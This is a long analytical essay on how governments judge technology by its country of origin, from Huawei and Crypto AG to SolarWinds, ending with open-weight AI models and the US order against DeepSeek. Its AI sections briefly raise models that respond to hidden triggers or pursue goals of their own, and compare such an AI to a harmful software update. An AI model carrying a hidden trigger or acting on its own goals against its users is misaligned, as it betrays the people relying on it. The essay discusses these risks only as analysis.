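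Sweden banned Huawei, and it had a domestic manufacturer, Ericsson, to protect. But Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, lobbied against the ban because he feared that China would retaliate against the company, and Ericsson's share of Chinese 5G contracts then fell sharply. If the government had imposed the ban to protect Ericsson, it would presumably have listened to Ekholm.

Commercial interest explains government action better if it means leadership in a technology rather than one company's sales. Li argues in a master's thesis on 5G restrictions that governments worried more about economic dependence on China than about their trade deficits. But fear of dependence is partly a security concern, so the commercial explanation becomes harder to separate from those based on rivalry or evidence.

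### Changing only the label

Nobody can assign countries to rivalries at random, but researchers can show people identical products with different national labels.

In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults debated a chatbot for three rounds. Some read that it was DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and the others that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. They all actually debated OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against whatever view they had expressed on government surveillance or social media.

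Before the debate, participants rated the chatbot labelled Chinese about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on good intentions and honesty, but just as competent. The debate then moved their opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale on average. Despite their distrust, the label made no detectable difference to how far their opinions moved.

How people respond to discounts is another measure of distrust. In *Public Opinion and National Security*, Singer (2024) asked British respondents whether their government should buy British or foreign CCTV cameras. Halving the price of American cameras reduced the probability of choosing British ones by 21%, while the same discount on Chinese cameras reduced it by only 7%. Singer concludes that people look for bargains when the seller is an ally but largely ignore price when it is a rival.

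These experiments vary the country on the label but not the relations between countries. Cheng (2026) came closer to testing rivalry itself in a pre-registered survey experiment, outlined in a seminar abstract. Messages presenting foreign technology as a national threat significantly lowered people's positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. Talk of rivalry can therefore create suspicion without any new information about the product, although a survey message is a weak substitute for years of tension between governments.

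Correcting people's facts may do little to remove suspicion of Chinese investment. In *When Facts Fail*, Kaeppel, Mo and colleagues (2026) asked 2,365 people in Germany to choose between imaginary foreign investments whose features varied at random. Chinese proposals were 40 percentage points less likely to be chosen than otherwise identical ones from the EU, and 20 points less likely than American ones. On average, respondents thought China owned about 33% of the foreign direct investment in Germany, when it owned about 1%. Learning the true figure made some of them more positive about the economic benefits but did not change their choices.

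That is less irrational than it sounds, because the correction covered only how much Chinese investment there was, not whether a Chinese investor would obey Beijing. Respondents also worried more about Germany's political autonomy than about its economy. The figures imply that American investors faced a penalty of about 20 points compared with European ones. About half of the Chinese penalty may therefore reflect a preference for investors closer to home, and rivalry or distrust of the Chinese government may account for the rest.

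Rühlig and Turcsányi polled 16,500 people in ten EU countries and Britain in autumn 2020. Trust in China and views of its foreign policy best predicted support for cooperating with China on 5G, followed by economic views. Concern about cybersecurity and opinions of Chinese technology came last. Yet only 33% wanted to cooperate with South Korea, compared with 32% for China and 66% for European partners. Europe has no comparable rivalry with South Korea, so rivalry alone may not explain the reluctance to cooperate with China.

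A simpler YouGov poll found that British trust in the computer maker Lenovo fell from 32% to 20% after respondents learned that the brand was Chinese. Trust in the phone maker Oppo fell from 13% to 9%. The poll asked the same people twice, and they answered questions about China in between, which may explain some of the drop.

This evidence is about public opinion, which governments often did not follow. In Latvia, 45% of people supported cooperation with Chinese vendors, but the country had no Chinese equipment in its 5G radio networks. In Germany, only 31% supported such cooperation. The experiments support the idea that labelling technology as a rival's lowers trust, but they cannot show that ministers reacted in the same way.

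### How an issue becomes a security matter

Officials normally weigh a supplier's price, quality and reliability. The theory of securitisation, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book, explains how an issue moves out of this kind of ordinary politics. A leader declares that something threatens the survival of the nation, or of something else people value. The leader can then take measures that the relevant audience would otherwise have rejected, but only if that audience accepts the declaration.

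The American campaign against Huawei follows these steps fairly closely. In August 2020 Washington launched the Clean Network programme, which presented Chinese technology as a long-term danger to the free world. The audience was mostly other governments, and the unusual measure was excluding a supplier without proof of spying. *5G Geopolitics* (Bilal, 2025) applies the theory to this campaign and concludes that Washington treated Chinese telecoms companies as a security threat to curb their global influence.

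The theory explains well why the standard of proof drops and why a ban is hard to undo. Once an audience has accepted that national survival is at stake, an official who proposes relaxing the rules is held responsible for anything that later goes wrong. But the theory was not meant to establish whether the threat is real. Leaders have to persuade people of real threats too, so Washington's campaign against Huawei does not show that it exaggerated the threat.

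### Control of the hubs

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offered a different account in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. They pointed out that most of the traffic in many global networks passes through a few hubs, so trade doesn't make countries depend on each other as equally as economists had often assumed. A state with legal authority over a hub, and the institutions to use that authority, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off (the "chokepoint effect").

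Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between the world's banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. The system was useful to these governments because almost every bank relied on it, not because its engineers had hidden a backdoor or a kill switch in it.

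This theory helps explain why a government might fear a supplier that has done nothing wrong. If Huawei built most of the world's 5G networks, Beijing could gain both kinds of power, and Washington might lose some of its own. The theory also helps explain why security and commercial motives are hard to separate, since every sale that makes a company more central to the network makes its home government more powerful. It is weaker on timing, because Huawei's gradual rise does not explain why Britain changed its mind in the summer of 2020. American control of chipmaking technology, which is also a chokepoint, explains that better.

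Trade in general also suffers when relations between countries worsen. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) finds that this effect is much weaker, and statistically insignificant, among formal allies. Allies have ways of settling disputes, and they may worry less about a partner's control of a hub. Until recently, few Europeans thought of American software as a weapon, despite Europe's many disagreements with Washington.

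### The ZTE reversal

In 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to shipping American technology to Iran in breach of sanctions. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that the company had lied about disciplining the employees involved, some of whom had received their full bonuses, and barred American companies from supplying it for seven years. Because ZTE needed American chips and software for its products, it stopped its main operations within a month.

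On 13 May President Trump announced that he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, were working to get ZTE back into business, because "too many jobs in China" had been lost. The next day he linked ZTE's case to the trade deal he was negotiating with Beijing. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by the US government, which lifted the ban in July.

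This is strong evidence that the president was willing to bargain with a measure his own officials had defended on national security grounds. It is weaker evidence about whether ZTE's equipment was dangerous, because the ban was a punishment for breaking sanctions and lying about it, not for spying. Congress was less willing to bargain, and in August it barred federal agencies from buying equipment from ZTE or Huawei.

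Trump treated Huawei in much the same way. In December 2018 he said he would intervene in the case against Meng Wanzhou if that helped to secure a trade deal. The following May, a week after his administration put Huawei on the Entity List, he called the company very dangerous and suggested in the same remarks that a trade deal might include it. If he meant both statements, either he was willing to give up some security for a good enough trade deal or he did not think the danger was very great.

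### Drones, cars, routers and memory chips

Restrictions later spread to products that had once attracted little official suspicion. During this period, relations between Washington and Beijing were getting worse, evidence of Chinese hacking was growing, and more products had cameras and internet connections. The dates alone therefore cannot show which of these mattered most. What each restriction covered and what the government had to prove to impose it are more helpful evidence.

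The US Army stopped using drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI in August 2017, citing cyber vulnerabilities. In December 2024 Congress gave the security agencies a year to assess DJI's products. If no agency completed an assessment, the FCC would have to add the company to its list of security threats, so DJI asked for the review. In December 2025 the FCC went further and put all foreign-made drones on the list, which prevented new models from being approved, though it soon exempted some that the Pentagon had cleared. Trump had ordered measures to build up the American drone industry that June. Suspicion of China does not explain why the rule also covers drones from allied countries, so industrial policy probably had a large part in it.

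Connected cars are a better example of rivalry drawing attention to a real risk. In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned connected cars with certain Chinese or Russian software, starting with the 2027 model year, and those with similar hardware from 2030. Officials feared that someone abroad could track American drivers or disable many cars at once. They cited no such attack, but it was clear enough how one could happen, because modern cars receive updates and carry cameras and microphones. China had restricted Teslas at military sites in 2021 over much the same worry. Protecting American carmakers may have been a motive here too, but a 100% tariff was already keeping most Chinese electric cars out, and the rule made American carmakers replace Chinese software in their own vehicles.

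With home routers, officials could cite real incidents in which hackers working for China had taken over large numbers of devices to disguise attacks on other targets. By late 2024 American agencies were investigating TP-Link, a router maker founded in China with a large share of the American market. But the hackers had also used old routers from the American brands Cisco and Netgear, so the incidents supported stricter security standards at least as well as a ban on Chinese products. In March 2026 the FCC stopped approving new consumer routers made abroad, whatever their maker's nationality. As with drones, the evidence was about security, but the regulator based its restriction on whether products were made domestically.

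China's 2023 measure against Micron's memory chips is the hardest to explain by evidence. The Cyberspace Administration of China said it had found "relatively serious" security problems but did not publish any. It had opened its review on 31 March, the day Japan announced limits on exports of chipmaking equipment, following similar American restrictions the previous October. Chinese buyers could get memory chips from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, or from Chinese manufacturers, so Beijing could punish an American company with little harm to its own industry. It took no comparable step that spring against Intel or Nvidia, although their processors would have been far more useful to a spy and were much harder to replace.

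## What judging technology by its origin gets wrong

Governments that restrict a rival's products mostly don't restrict products from home, allies or neutral countries. They can make the mistake of banning a product that would never have harmed them, or of trusting one that does. The table sorts some well-documented cases, with the strength of the public evidence in brackets.

| | The product harmed its users | No confirmed harm |
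|---|---|---|
| Buyers distrusted the source | Justified suspicion: GoldenSpy, a backdoor in Chinese tax software (strong); Crypto AG's cipher machines, which Moscow and Beijing never bought (very strong) | Possible false alarm: Supermicro's servers (no public proof of the reported spy chips, and many denials) |
| Buyers trusted the source | Missed danger: Crypto AG's machines, for most other governments (very strong); American equipment that the NSA intercepted (strong); SolarWinds' software (very strong); American phone networks (strong) | Justified trust: the machines Crypto AG sold to the Swiss government (fairly strong) |

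Huawei's base stations, Kaspersky's antivirus and Nvidia's H20 chip are left out here because nobody has publicly shown whether any of them secretly served a government. GoldenSpy is a clearer case. In 2020 the security firm Trustwave found that tax software a Chinese bank had told a Western company to install also opened a backdoor into the company's system. Trustwave could not establish who had ordered the backdoor.

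### A neutral supplier with secret owners

Crypto AG made encryption machines that governments bought for their diplomats, soldiers and spies. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, was a Russian-born Swede who had made a fortune from a portable cipher machine that the US Army used in the Second World War. He moved his business to Switzerland around 1950 because he disliked Swedish taxes and export limits, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. The move also let him benefit from Switzerland's reputation as a neutral country.

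Miller's *The intelligence coup of the century*, a Washington Post investigation, revealed the company's secret in February 2020. It also ran in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. The investigation drew on a 96-page internal CIA history and a parallel German account. American and German officials did not dispute the documents, and a Swiss parliamentary committee obtained its own copy of the CIA history and confirmed it was authentic. The people who wrote the history were proud of the operation and may have exaggerated its success, but they had little reason to invent it.

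In 1951 Hagelin had dinner in Washington with William Friedman, an American codebreaker and old friend, and agreed to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. Other countries would get weaker ones. He didn't always keep to the agreement. By 1957 unsold machines were piling up, and he secretly sold 347 of the better ones to countries the United States hadn't approved, according to Crypto Museum.

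American influence over the machines grew when electronics replaced gears. In 1967 Crypto AG launched a model whose inner workings the NSA had designed. The company made secure versions for friendly governments and rigged ones for everybody else. The rigged machines produced output that looked random but repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern.

In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the Swiss encryption company Crypto AG for about $5.75 million, with each paying half. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their ownership through shell companies and shares that carried no names. Only one member of the new board knew the CIA was involved.

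Miller says more than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's machines, while the historians Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring say over sixty did. The biggest customers in 1981 were Saudi Arabia, Iran, Italy, Indonesia, Iraq, Libya, Jordan and South Korea. India, Pakistan and the Vatican also bought the machines. So did the South American dictatorships behind Operation Condor, a joint campaign against their opponents, according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020).

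At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto AG machines. The Americans also wanted to spy on NATO members such as Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, which shocked the Germans. The BND sold its half of the company to the CIA for $17 million in 1993 because it feared exposure. The CIA carried on the operation until 2018, when it sold what remained of the company.

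### Why most customers kept buying

The Soviet Union and China correctly suspected Crypto AG of having Western ties and never bought from it. They judged the company by those ties more than by its origin.

Governments that relied on how the machines behaved had more trouble detecting the weaknesses, because the owners wanted flaws that would pass the usual statistical tests and look like mistakes if anyone found them. The company's own engineers noticed, but they could see the designs. Mengia Caflisch and Jürg Spörndli found they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original. Another engineer, Peter Frutiger, apparently repaired Syria's machines without permission. The chief executive fired him in 1977, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages.

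Customers had clues too. Argentina suspected its Crypto AG machines after losing the Falklands War in 1982. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a respected Swedish mathematician who secretly worked for its owners, to Buenos Aires. He blamed an old speech scrambler and said the main product was unbreakable, and the Argentines kept buying.

In 1986 President Reagan described Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin disco in enough detail to reveal that the Americans had read them. Iran knew that Libya also bought from Crypto AG. In 1992 it arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing of the rigging, and held him for nine months until the company paid $1 million. Bühler then took his suspicions to the Swiss press, and in 1995 the Baltimore Sun exposed some of the NSA's dealings with the company. At least half a dozen countries, including Italy, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, cancelled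 or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

Leaving Crypto AG would not necessarily have helped its customers, though staying looks foolish now. According to a fact sheet that the Swiss committee saw in 2007, many manufacturers built weaknesses into devices for some customers at the urging of the United States and some of its allies. The CIA also secretly bought a second encryption company and propped up a third. Poorer countries often lacked the money or experts to replace their machines. Crypto AG also bribed officials and smeared its competitors. Customers may also have reassured one another. Andreas Linde, who bought the international business in 2018, said he had assumed that the governments still using its products had tested them thoroughly.

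Swiss police tried in 1994 and 1995 to find out who owned Crypto AG, but failed. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) explains that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 and told neither the police nor the minister. The service was using what it knew to read other countries' messages.

The Swiss government appears to have received only secure machines from Crypto AG. The committee attributed this to the government's ability to inspect and influence the designs, which it thought was possible only with a domestic manufacturer, and concluded that the government should not buy encryption abroad. But another Swiss company, Omnisec, sold weak devices to federal agencies, including the intelligence services. The Swiss found and fixed the weakness some time between 2002 and 2008. Buying from a domestic company gave the government better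 access to the product but did not guarantee that the seller was loyal.

### Tampering between the factory and the customer

The NSA could also spy through a company's products without owning the company. *How the NSA Tampers with US-Made Internet Routers* (Greenwald, 2014) cites a June 2010 report leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. In it, the head of an NSA department described how the agency intercepted routers, servers and other network equipment on their way to foreign customers, added surveillance tools, resealed the boxes and sent them on. Several months later, one of these devices gave the agency access to a foreign network.

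This is strong evidence because it is the agency's internal account of its own work. What the manufacturers knew is less clear. One photograph reportedly showed NSA staff opening a box from Cisco, the American network equipment maker. Cisco said it did not know of any tampering, according to WGBH (2014), and Greenwald called the company's knowledge "unclear". Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama that customers trusted the company to deliver sound products to their doorsteps, and asked for rules of conduct, as Scuiletti reported in *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance* (2014).

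The House committee issued its warning about Huawei two years after the NSA report. Greenwald suspects that such warnings were partly meant to stop Chinese equipment from displacing American equipment that the NSA could reach. That is plausible, but he offers no document to support it. The programme also makes a more innocent explanation possible, since officials who have tampered with exported equipment know that tampering works and may reasonably expect China to do the same.

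### Loyal suppliers, hacked

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. In December 2020, the American security firm FireEye was investigating a breach of its own network when it discovered that hackers had planted malicious code in Orion's updates. Some 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The hackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, but Russia denied involvement.

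The victims of the SolarWinds hack included the Department of Homeland Security, which had ordered agencies to remove Kaspersky three years earlier, and the Commerce Department, which would later ban it altogether. Officials had feared that Russia might use a Russian company's updates against them, but it used an American company's. The evidence is very strong because many independent analysts examined the altered updates. The hackers tampered with the software while SolarWinds was building it from source code, so anyone reading the source code would have missed the change. Britain had tried to match Huawei's source code to its finished software to catch this kind of discrepancy, but few customers asked American suppliers for a similar check.

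Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that American officials link to Chinese intelligence. By December 2024 the White House had counted at least nine American telecoms companies among its victims. The hackers collected many call records and intercepted some communications of people in politics, including members of both presidential campaigns. They also reached systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. American law required this access for investigators, and it became useful to a foreign state. AT&T and Verizon acknowledged the intrusions. China denies responsibility, but security agencies from a dozen other countries later joined the United States in blaming hackers working for China.

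The carriers had largely avoided Huawei, but the hackers broke into networks built mostly from Western equipment. The government responded less strictly than it had to Huawei. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks against such intrusions. The carriers objected, and that November a new majority on the commission withdrew the ruling, calling it unlawful and ineffective and citing the carriers' voluntary improvements. The FCC was still making rules against Chinese equipment at the time. The withdrawal may have had good legal grounds, but regulators would be unlikely to accept voluntary improvements from Huawei.

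### The chip nobody has produced

Supermicro, a Californian server maker, got some of its circuit boards from contractors in China. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added chips the size of a grain of rice to these boards. According to the story, Amazon found the chips while considering buying another company, and Apple found one too.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called the story "100 percent a lie", according to DatacenterDynamics, and Amazon also denied it. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA adviser, said that people across the industry were losing their minds over the report and "nobody's found anything", according to MacRumors' *NSA Senior Advisor Latest to Question Report* (2018). An outside firm hired by Supermicro reported no malicious hardware, according to CyberScoop's *Supermicro concludes 'Big Hack' investigation, says no tampering*. Supermicro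 later said that no customer or government agency had ever told it of finding such a chip.

Bloomberg stood by its first story and, in *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021), described it as part of a longer series of events. *The Long Hack* reported that in 2010 the Pentagon found thousands of its servers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in the chips that start the machines. It also reported that hackers broke into Intel in 2014 through a server that had downloaded malware from a supplier's update site. If true, the Intel case would be closer to SolarWinds than to a case of a disloyal manufacturer. Matt Tait, a security researcher quoted in Fortune (2021), objected that the story rested on "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" and that Bloomberg should have published documents or nothing.

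Denials alone would not settle whether spies put chips on Supermicro boards. In 1994, Crypto AG's chief executive went on Swiss television and disputed charges he knew were true, and the CIA thought he may have saved the operation. But if spies had added chips to boards in many companies' data centres, a sceptical engineer could have found one and shown it publicly, and nobody has done so in the years since the story appeared. A small operation against a few targets remains possible. The chip story is probably a false alarm, and the broader claims about Supermicro remain unproven.

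### What a supplier's nationality can tell a buyer

A buyer can find out in a minute where a company is based, and the answer is some evidence of motive, because a rival state has more reason than most to misuse a product. Suspicion based on origin can be justified and still miss most of the danger, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a government uses 1,000 products, 100 of them from a rival state. Five per cent of the rival's products work against their users, compared with 1% of the others. The rival's products are five times as likely to do so, but nine of the 14 harmful products come from elsewhere. Banning everything from the rival would remove the other five, along with 95 harmless products.

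The cases in this section don't show how common tampering is in American products compared with Chinese or Russian ones, and the real proportions are unknown. Much of what the public knows about American tampering comes from Snowden and from a CIA history that someone gave to journalists. No comparable history of rigged exports has leaked from Chinese or Russian intelligence, so the known cases may make American products look worse by comparison than they are.

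A supplier's nationality also does little to predict harm that nobody intends. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the American security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The next day, the Russian firm Kaspersky had to stop selling to new American customers, partly because of the harm its updates might do. Like the CrowdStrike update, an AI system acting on its own goals could cause harm without any enemy directing it.

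### When a ban without proof makes sense

The bans on Huawei and Kaspersky may still have been right. Missing a danger in one supplier's product is no reason to accept the same danger in another's. Moscow and Beijing protected themselves from Crypto AG by avoiding its machines, without proving that anything was wrong with them. Iran had good reason to suspect the machines but kept buying them, and during its war with Iraq, American spies could read 80 to 90% of the Iranian messages they intercepted.

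The case for acting early is best when inspection is weak and removal is slow. Suppose that removing some equipment costs $1 billion today and will cost $1.2 billion in a year, because operators keep installing more. During that year there is a 2% chance of an attack that would cost $5 billion, so waiting adds $100 million in expected harm. If *q* is the chance that a year of inspection clears the equipment and makes removal unnecessary, waiting is cheaper only when

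(1 − *q*) × $1.2 billion + $0.1 billion < $1 billion

which means that *q* must be above 25%. These figures are invented too, but Britain spent about a decade inspecting Huawei without getting that kind of answer, and a clean result from a weak inspection barely lowers the probability of a planted flaw.

As with Kaspersky, the argument works only if the replacement is safer, so the government has to check the replacement too.

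### Assuming that any component may be compromised

Engineers can also design a system on the assumption that any part of it may already be under someone else's control. The best-known version is "zero trust", a term the analyst John Kindervag popularised in 2010. In older network designs, a program that got past the outer defences could often move around freely. Under zero trust, every person, device and program must prove its identity and its right to each thing it requests, and gets only the access its job requires. After SolarWinds, President Biden ordered federal agencies to plan a move to zero trust.

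A monitoring program like Orion could then reach only the machines it monitors and contact only approved outside addresses. A tampered update might still get in, but it could do less damage, and any attempt to exceed those limits might set off an alarm. The maker's nationality would matter less because the same limits would apply to every maker's software.

Encryption can protect messages on a network users don't trust. In December 2024, in response to Salt Typhoon, the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use apps with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. A spy inside the phone company sees scrambled text, though he may still learn who contacted whom. Encryption would not stop him from shutting down the network, one of the dangers Australia feared from 5G.

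Somebody also has to make the encryption, and Crypto AG's customers had bought its machines for this purpose. One answer is to encrypt everything twice, with products from two suppliers, as the NSA requires when agencies protect classified data with commercial products. If each product has a 5% chance of being rigged and the two are independent, the chance that both are rigged is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But the two may not be independent, since a country that added a second company's machine to its Crypto AG one might have picked the other firm that the CIA owned.

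These designs are also expensive, and old equipment often cannot support them. Some products, such as antivirus software, need too much access for the approach to work well, so a customer choosing between Kaspersky and an American competitor still has to decide which company to trust.

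## AI models from a rival country: the same suspicion applied to trained software

An open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and adapt, avoids some of the problems that made Kaspersky's software hard to trust. A company can copy the model to its own machine and disconnect that machine from the internet. The developer then receives no data and cannot send or withhold updates, so a Chinese developer could not change a copy in an American data centre even if Beijing ordered it to.

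But the company cannot read the file to find out how the model will behave. The parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and gets a probability for each possible next word. No programmer wrote the weights. The developer started with roughly random numbers and had computers adjust them repeatedly until the output came closer to what the developer wanted. Britain's inspectors could search Huawei's source code for calls to unsafe functions, but a model contains no line that instructs it to write worse code for a particular customer. People therefore learn how it behaves mostly by running it.

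Some narrower checks do work. Certain older file formats can carry a program that runs when someone loads the model, while newer ones hold only data. The delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it allowed only secure formats and verified files with cryptographic hashes (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that DoorDash has the same file the developer published, but not what the developer trained the model to do.

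Disconnecting the machine also has a drawback, because many companies want a model that can read email, search the web and edit code. A model with that access could send data out itself, or write code that contains a security hole and is then run on other machines.

Open models are also hard to trace because companies train them further on their own data, rename them and build them into other products. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had over 100,000 derivatives on the sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026. Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, built its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A programmer using Composer 2 could easily take it for a wholly American product.

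### The order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a cheap open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which bars civilian federal agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have.

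DHS used FASCSA, a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal procurement that grew out of the Kaspersky directive. Under the law, a council of agencies recommends an exclusion, and the company has 30 days to respond. After an order is issued, the company has 60 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, which ruled against Kaspersky. The government publishes the orders but not the recommendations behind them, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025). That first order excluded Acronis, a Swiss company, from intelligence agencies' systems.

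The DeepSeek order almost certainly took effect on 24 July, when Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it. DHS published it almost three months later, on 20 October. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) takes the July date from the notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. MeriTalk and the law firm Wiley, in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), give the same date. However, CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June, and Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) gives 26 July.

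Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors". His grounds look quite different depending on how an agency uses the model:

| Ground | An employee uses DeepSeek's app or website | An agency runs a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Data transfer | Account details and prompts go to servers in China | DeepSeek gets nothing, unless the model or the software around it can reach the internet |
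| Security flaws | Researchers found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app | The app's flaws are irrelevant, but the file could carry malware |
| Slanted output | Likely on topics Beijing censors | Also likely, unless someone retrains the model |
| The model's own conduct | Possible | Possible, and harder to rule out than malware |

Data transfer is the best-supported ground for suspicion. DeepSeek stores prompts in China, where the government can demand them and the company cannot easily refuse. A federal employee who pastes in a draft contract exposes it to such a demand. DHS also warned that DeepSeek may "digitally fingerprint" users, which means recognising a device by its combination of settings. CyberScoop points out that some of these privacy concerns would apply to American models too. Every chatbot that runs on its developer's servers receives what users type, so the difference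 is which government can ask for it.

The evidence of security flaws in DeepSeek's models is weaker than it looks. DHS said the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited concerned the iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). TechRadar's *US Government issues order to remove all DeepSeek products* names the source as the mobile security firm NowSecure, which found in early 2025 that the app sent some data without encryption and used an encryption key written into its code. Those are serious mistakes, but they don't affect someone who downloads only the weights and never installs the app.

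MeriTalk reports that DHS also warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful content, a reason that most other accounts of the order leave out.

DHS was mostly worried about a Chinese company receiving American data, much as it had worried about Kaspersky nine years earlier. None of the reported grounds concerns a model that responds to a hidden trigger (an input that sets off behavior ordinary testing does not show) or pursues goals of its own.

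### How far the order reaches

The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". This goes beyond its best evidence, because an agency would have to remove an American company's product even if the company ran the DeepSeek model on its own servers and sent nothing to China.

There are sensible reasons for a broad rule. An agency may be unable to tell whether a supplier's chatbot runs in Virginia or sends prompts to Hangzhou, and switching chatbots is usually cheap. Even a small risk could justify the switch under the expected-cost reasoning that the D.C. Circuit accepted in the Kaspersky case.

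The phrase "developed using" is hard to apply, though. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models that it had made by training other developers' models on R1's output. Two of them started from Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The order plainly covers these, because they come from DeepSeek. It is less clear whether it covers a Llama model that an American company trains on R1's answers itself, since the weights would be American in origin but part of the behaviour would come from DeepSeek. A supplier who only used DeepSeek to help write an ordinary program might also wonder whether the phrase applies to that program.

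Standard clauses in civilian contracts require contractors to make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used DeepSeek products, and to report any they find within three business days. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception, and could cite grounds such as the effect on a critical function. DHS must review the order every year.

The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued separate orders for their own systems. Neither gave reasons, and the civilian order is broader, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

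The civilian order names only DeepSeek, although Alibaba and Moonshot are subject to the same Chinese laws. If jurisdiction is the problem, an agency gains very little by replacing DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen.

### Earlier limits, at home and abroad

Much of the American government had already acted. The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, days after R1 became famous, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, and states including Texas, Virginia and New York set their own limits. The House of Representatives told its staff not to install the software because hackers were "already exploiting DeepSeek to deliver malicious software", as quoted in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and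 State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). That warning was about criminals, who could exploit any popular product this way.

Belgium, Italy and Taiwan have barred officials from using DeepSeek, and Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands have restricted it, according to Cybernews. Privacy law partly explains these measures. Italy's data protection authority acted in January 2025 after DeepSeek told it that European law did not apply to the company. Rivalry alone is a poor explanation, because several of these governments have no major dispute with Beijing.

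South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025 over concerns about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The same month, the country's privacy regulator had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of the app. The regulator found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, without consent. DeepSeek stopped, and downloads resumed in April. The regulator had judged the app by its conduct and relaxed the restriction when DeepSeek corrected a specific fault. The American order has no comparable condition that DeepSeek could meet, since the company cannot move itself out of Chinese jurisdiction.

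### The House report and the comparison with Huawei

In April 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began investigating American companies that use Chinese AI models. Their committees, House Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China, published the findings on 20 November in the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The report opens with Huawei, ZTE and the drone maker DJI. In each case, the chairmen write, a cheap foreign product spread because it worked, the warning came early and the government responded too late. They fear that AI will be worse because anyone can adapt and rename a model.

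The investigators examined three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere built Composer 2 on Kimi. The companies said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token (a word or fragment of a word) as Chinese ones.

In August 2026, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, and most of those were Chinese. The committees warn that this figure may understate their use, because OpenRouter has no data on models that companies run themselves. The figure may also overstate their use, because a service for comparing models attracts customers who shop around on price.

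The report's concerns fall into several groups, and only some of them are about whether a model is loyal to its user.

The first is dependence. The committees argue that Beijing wants foreigners to rely on its models and will later raise the price. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does. Beijing could deny American companies the next version, and the harm would grow as the old one aged, but this gives it much less power than being able to switch off a phone network.

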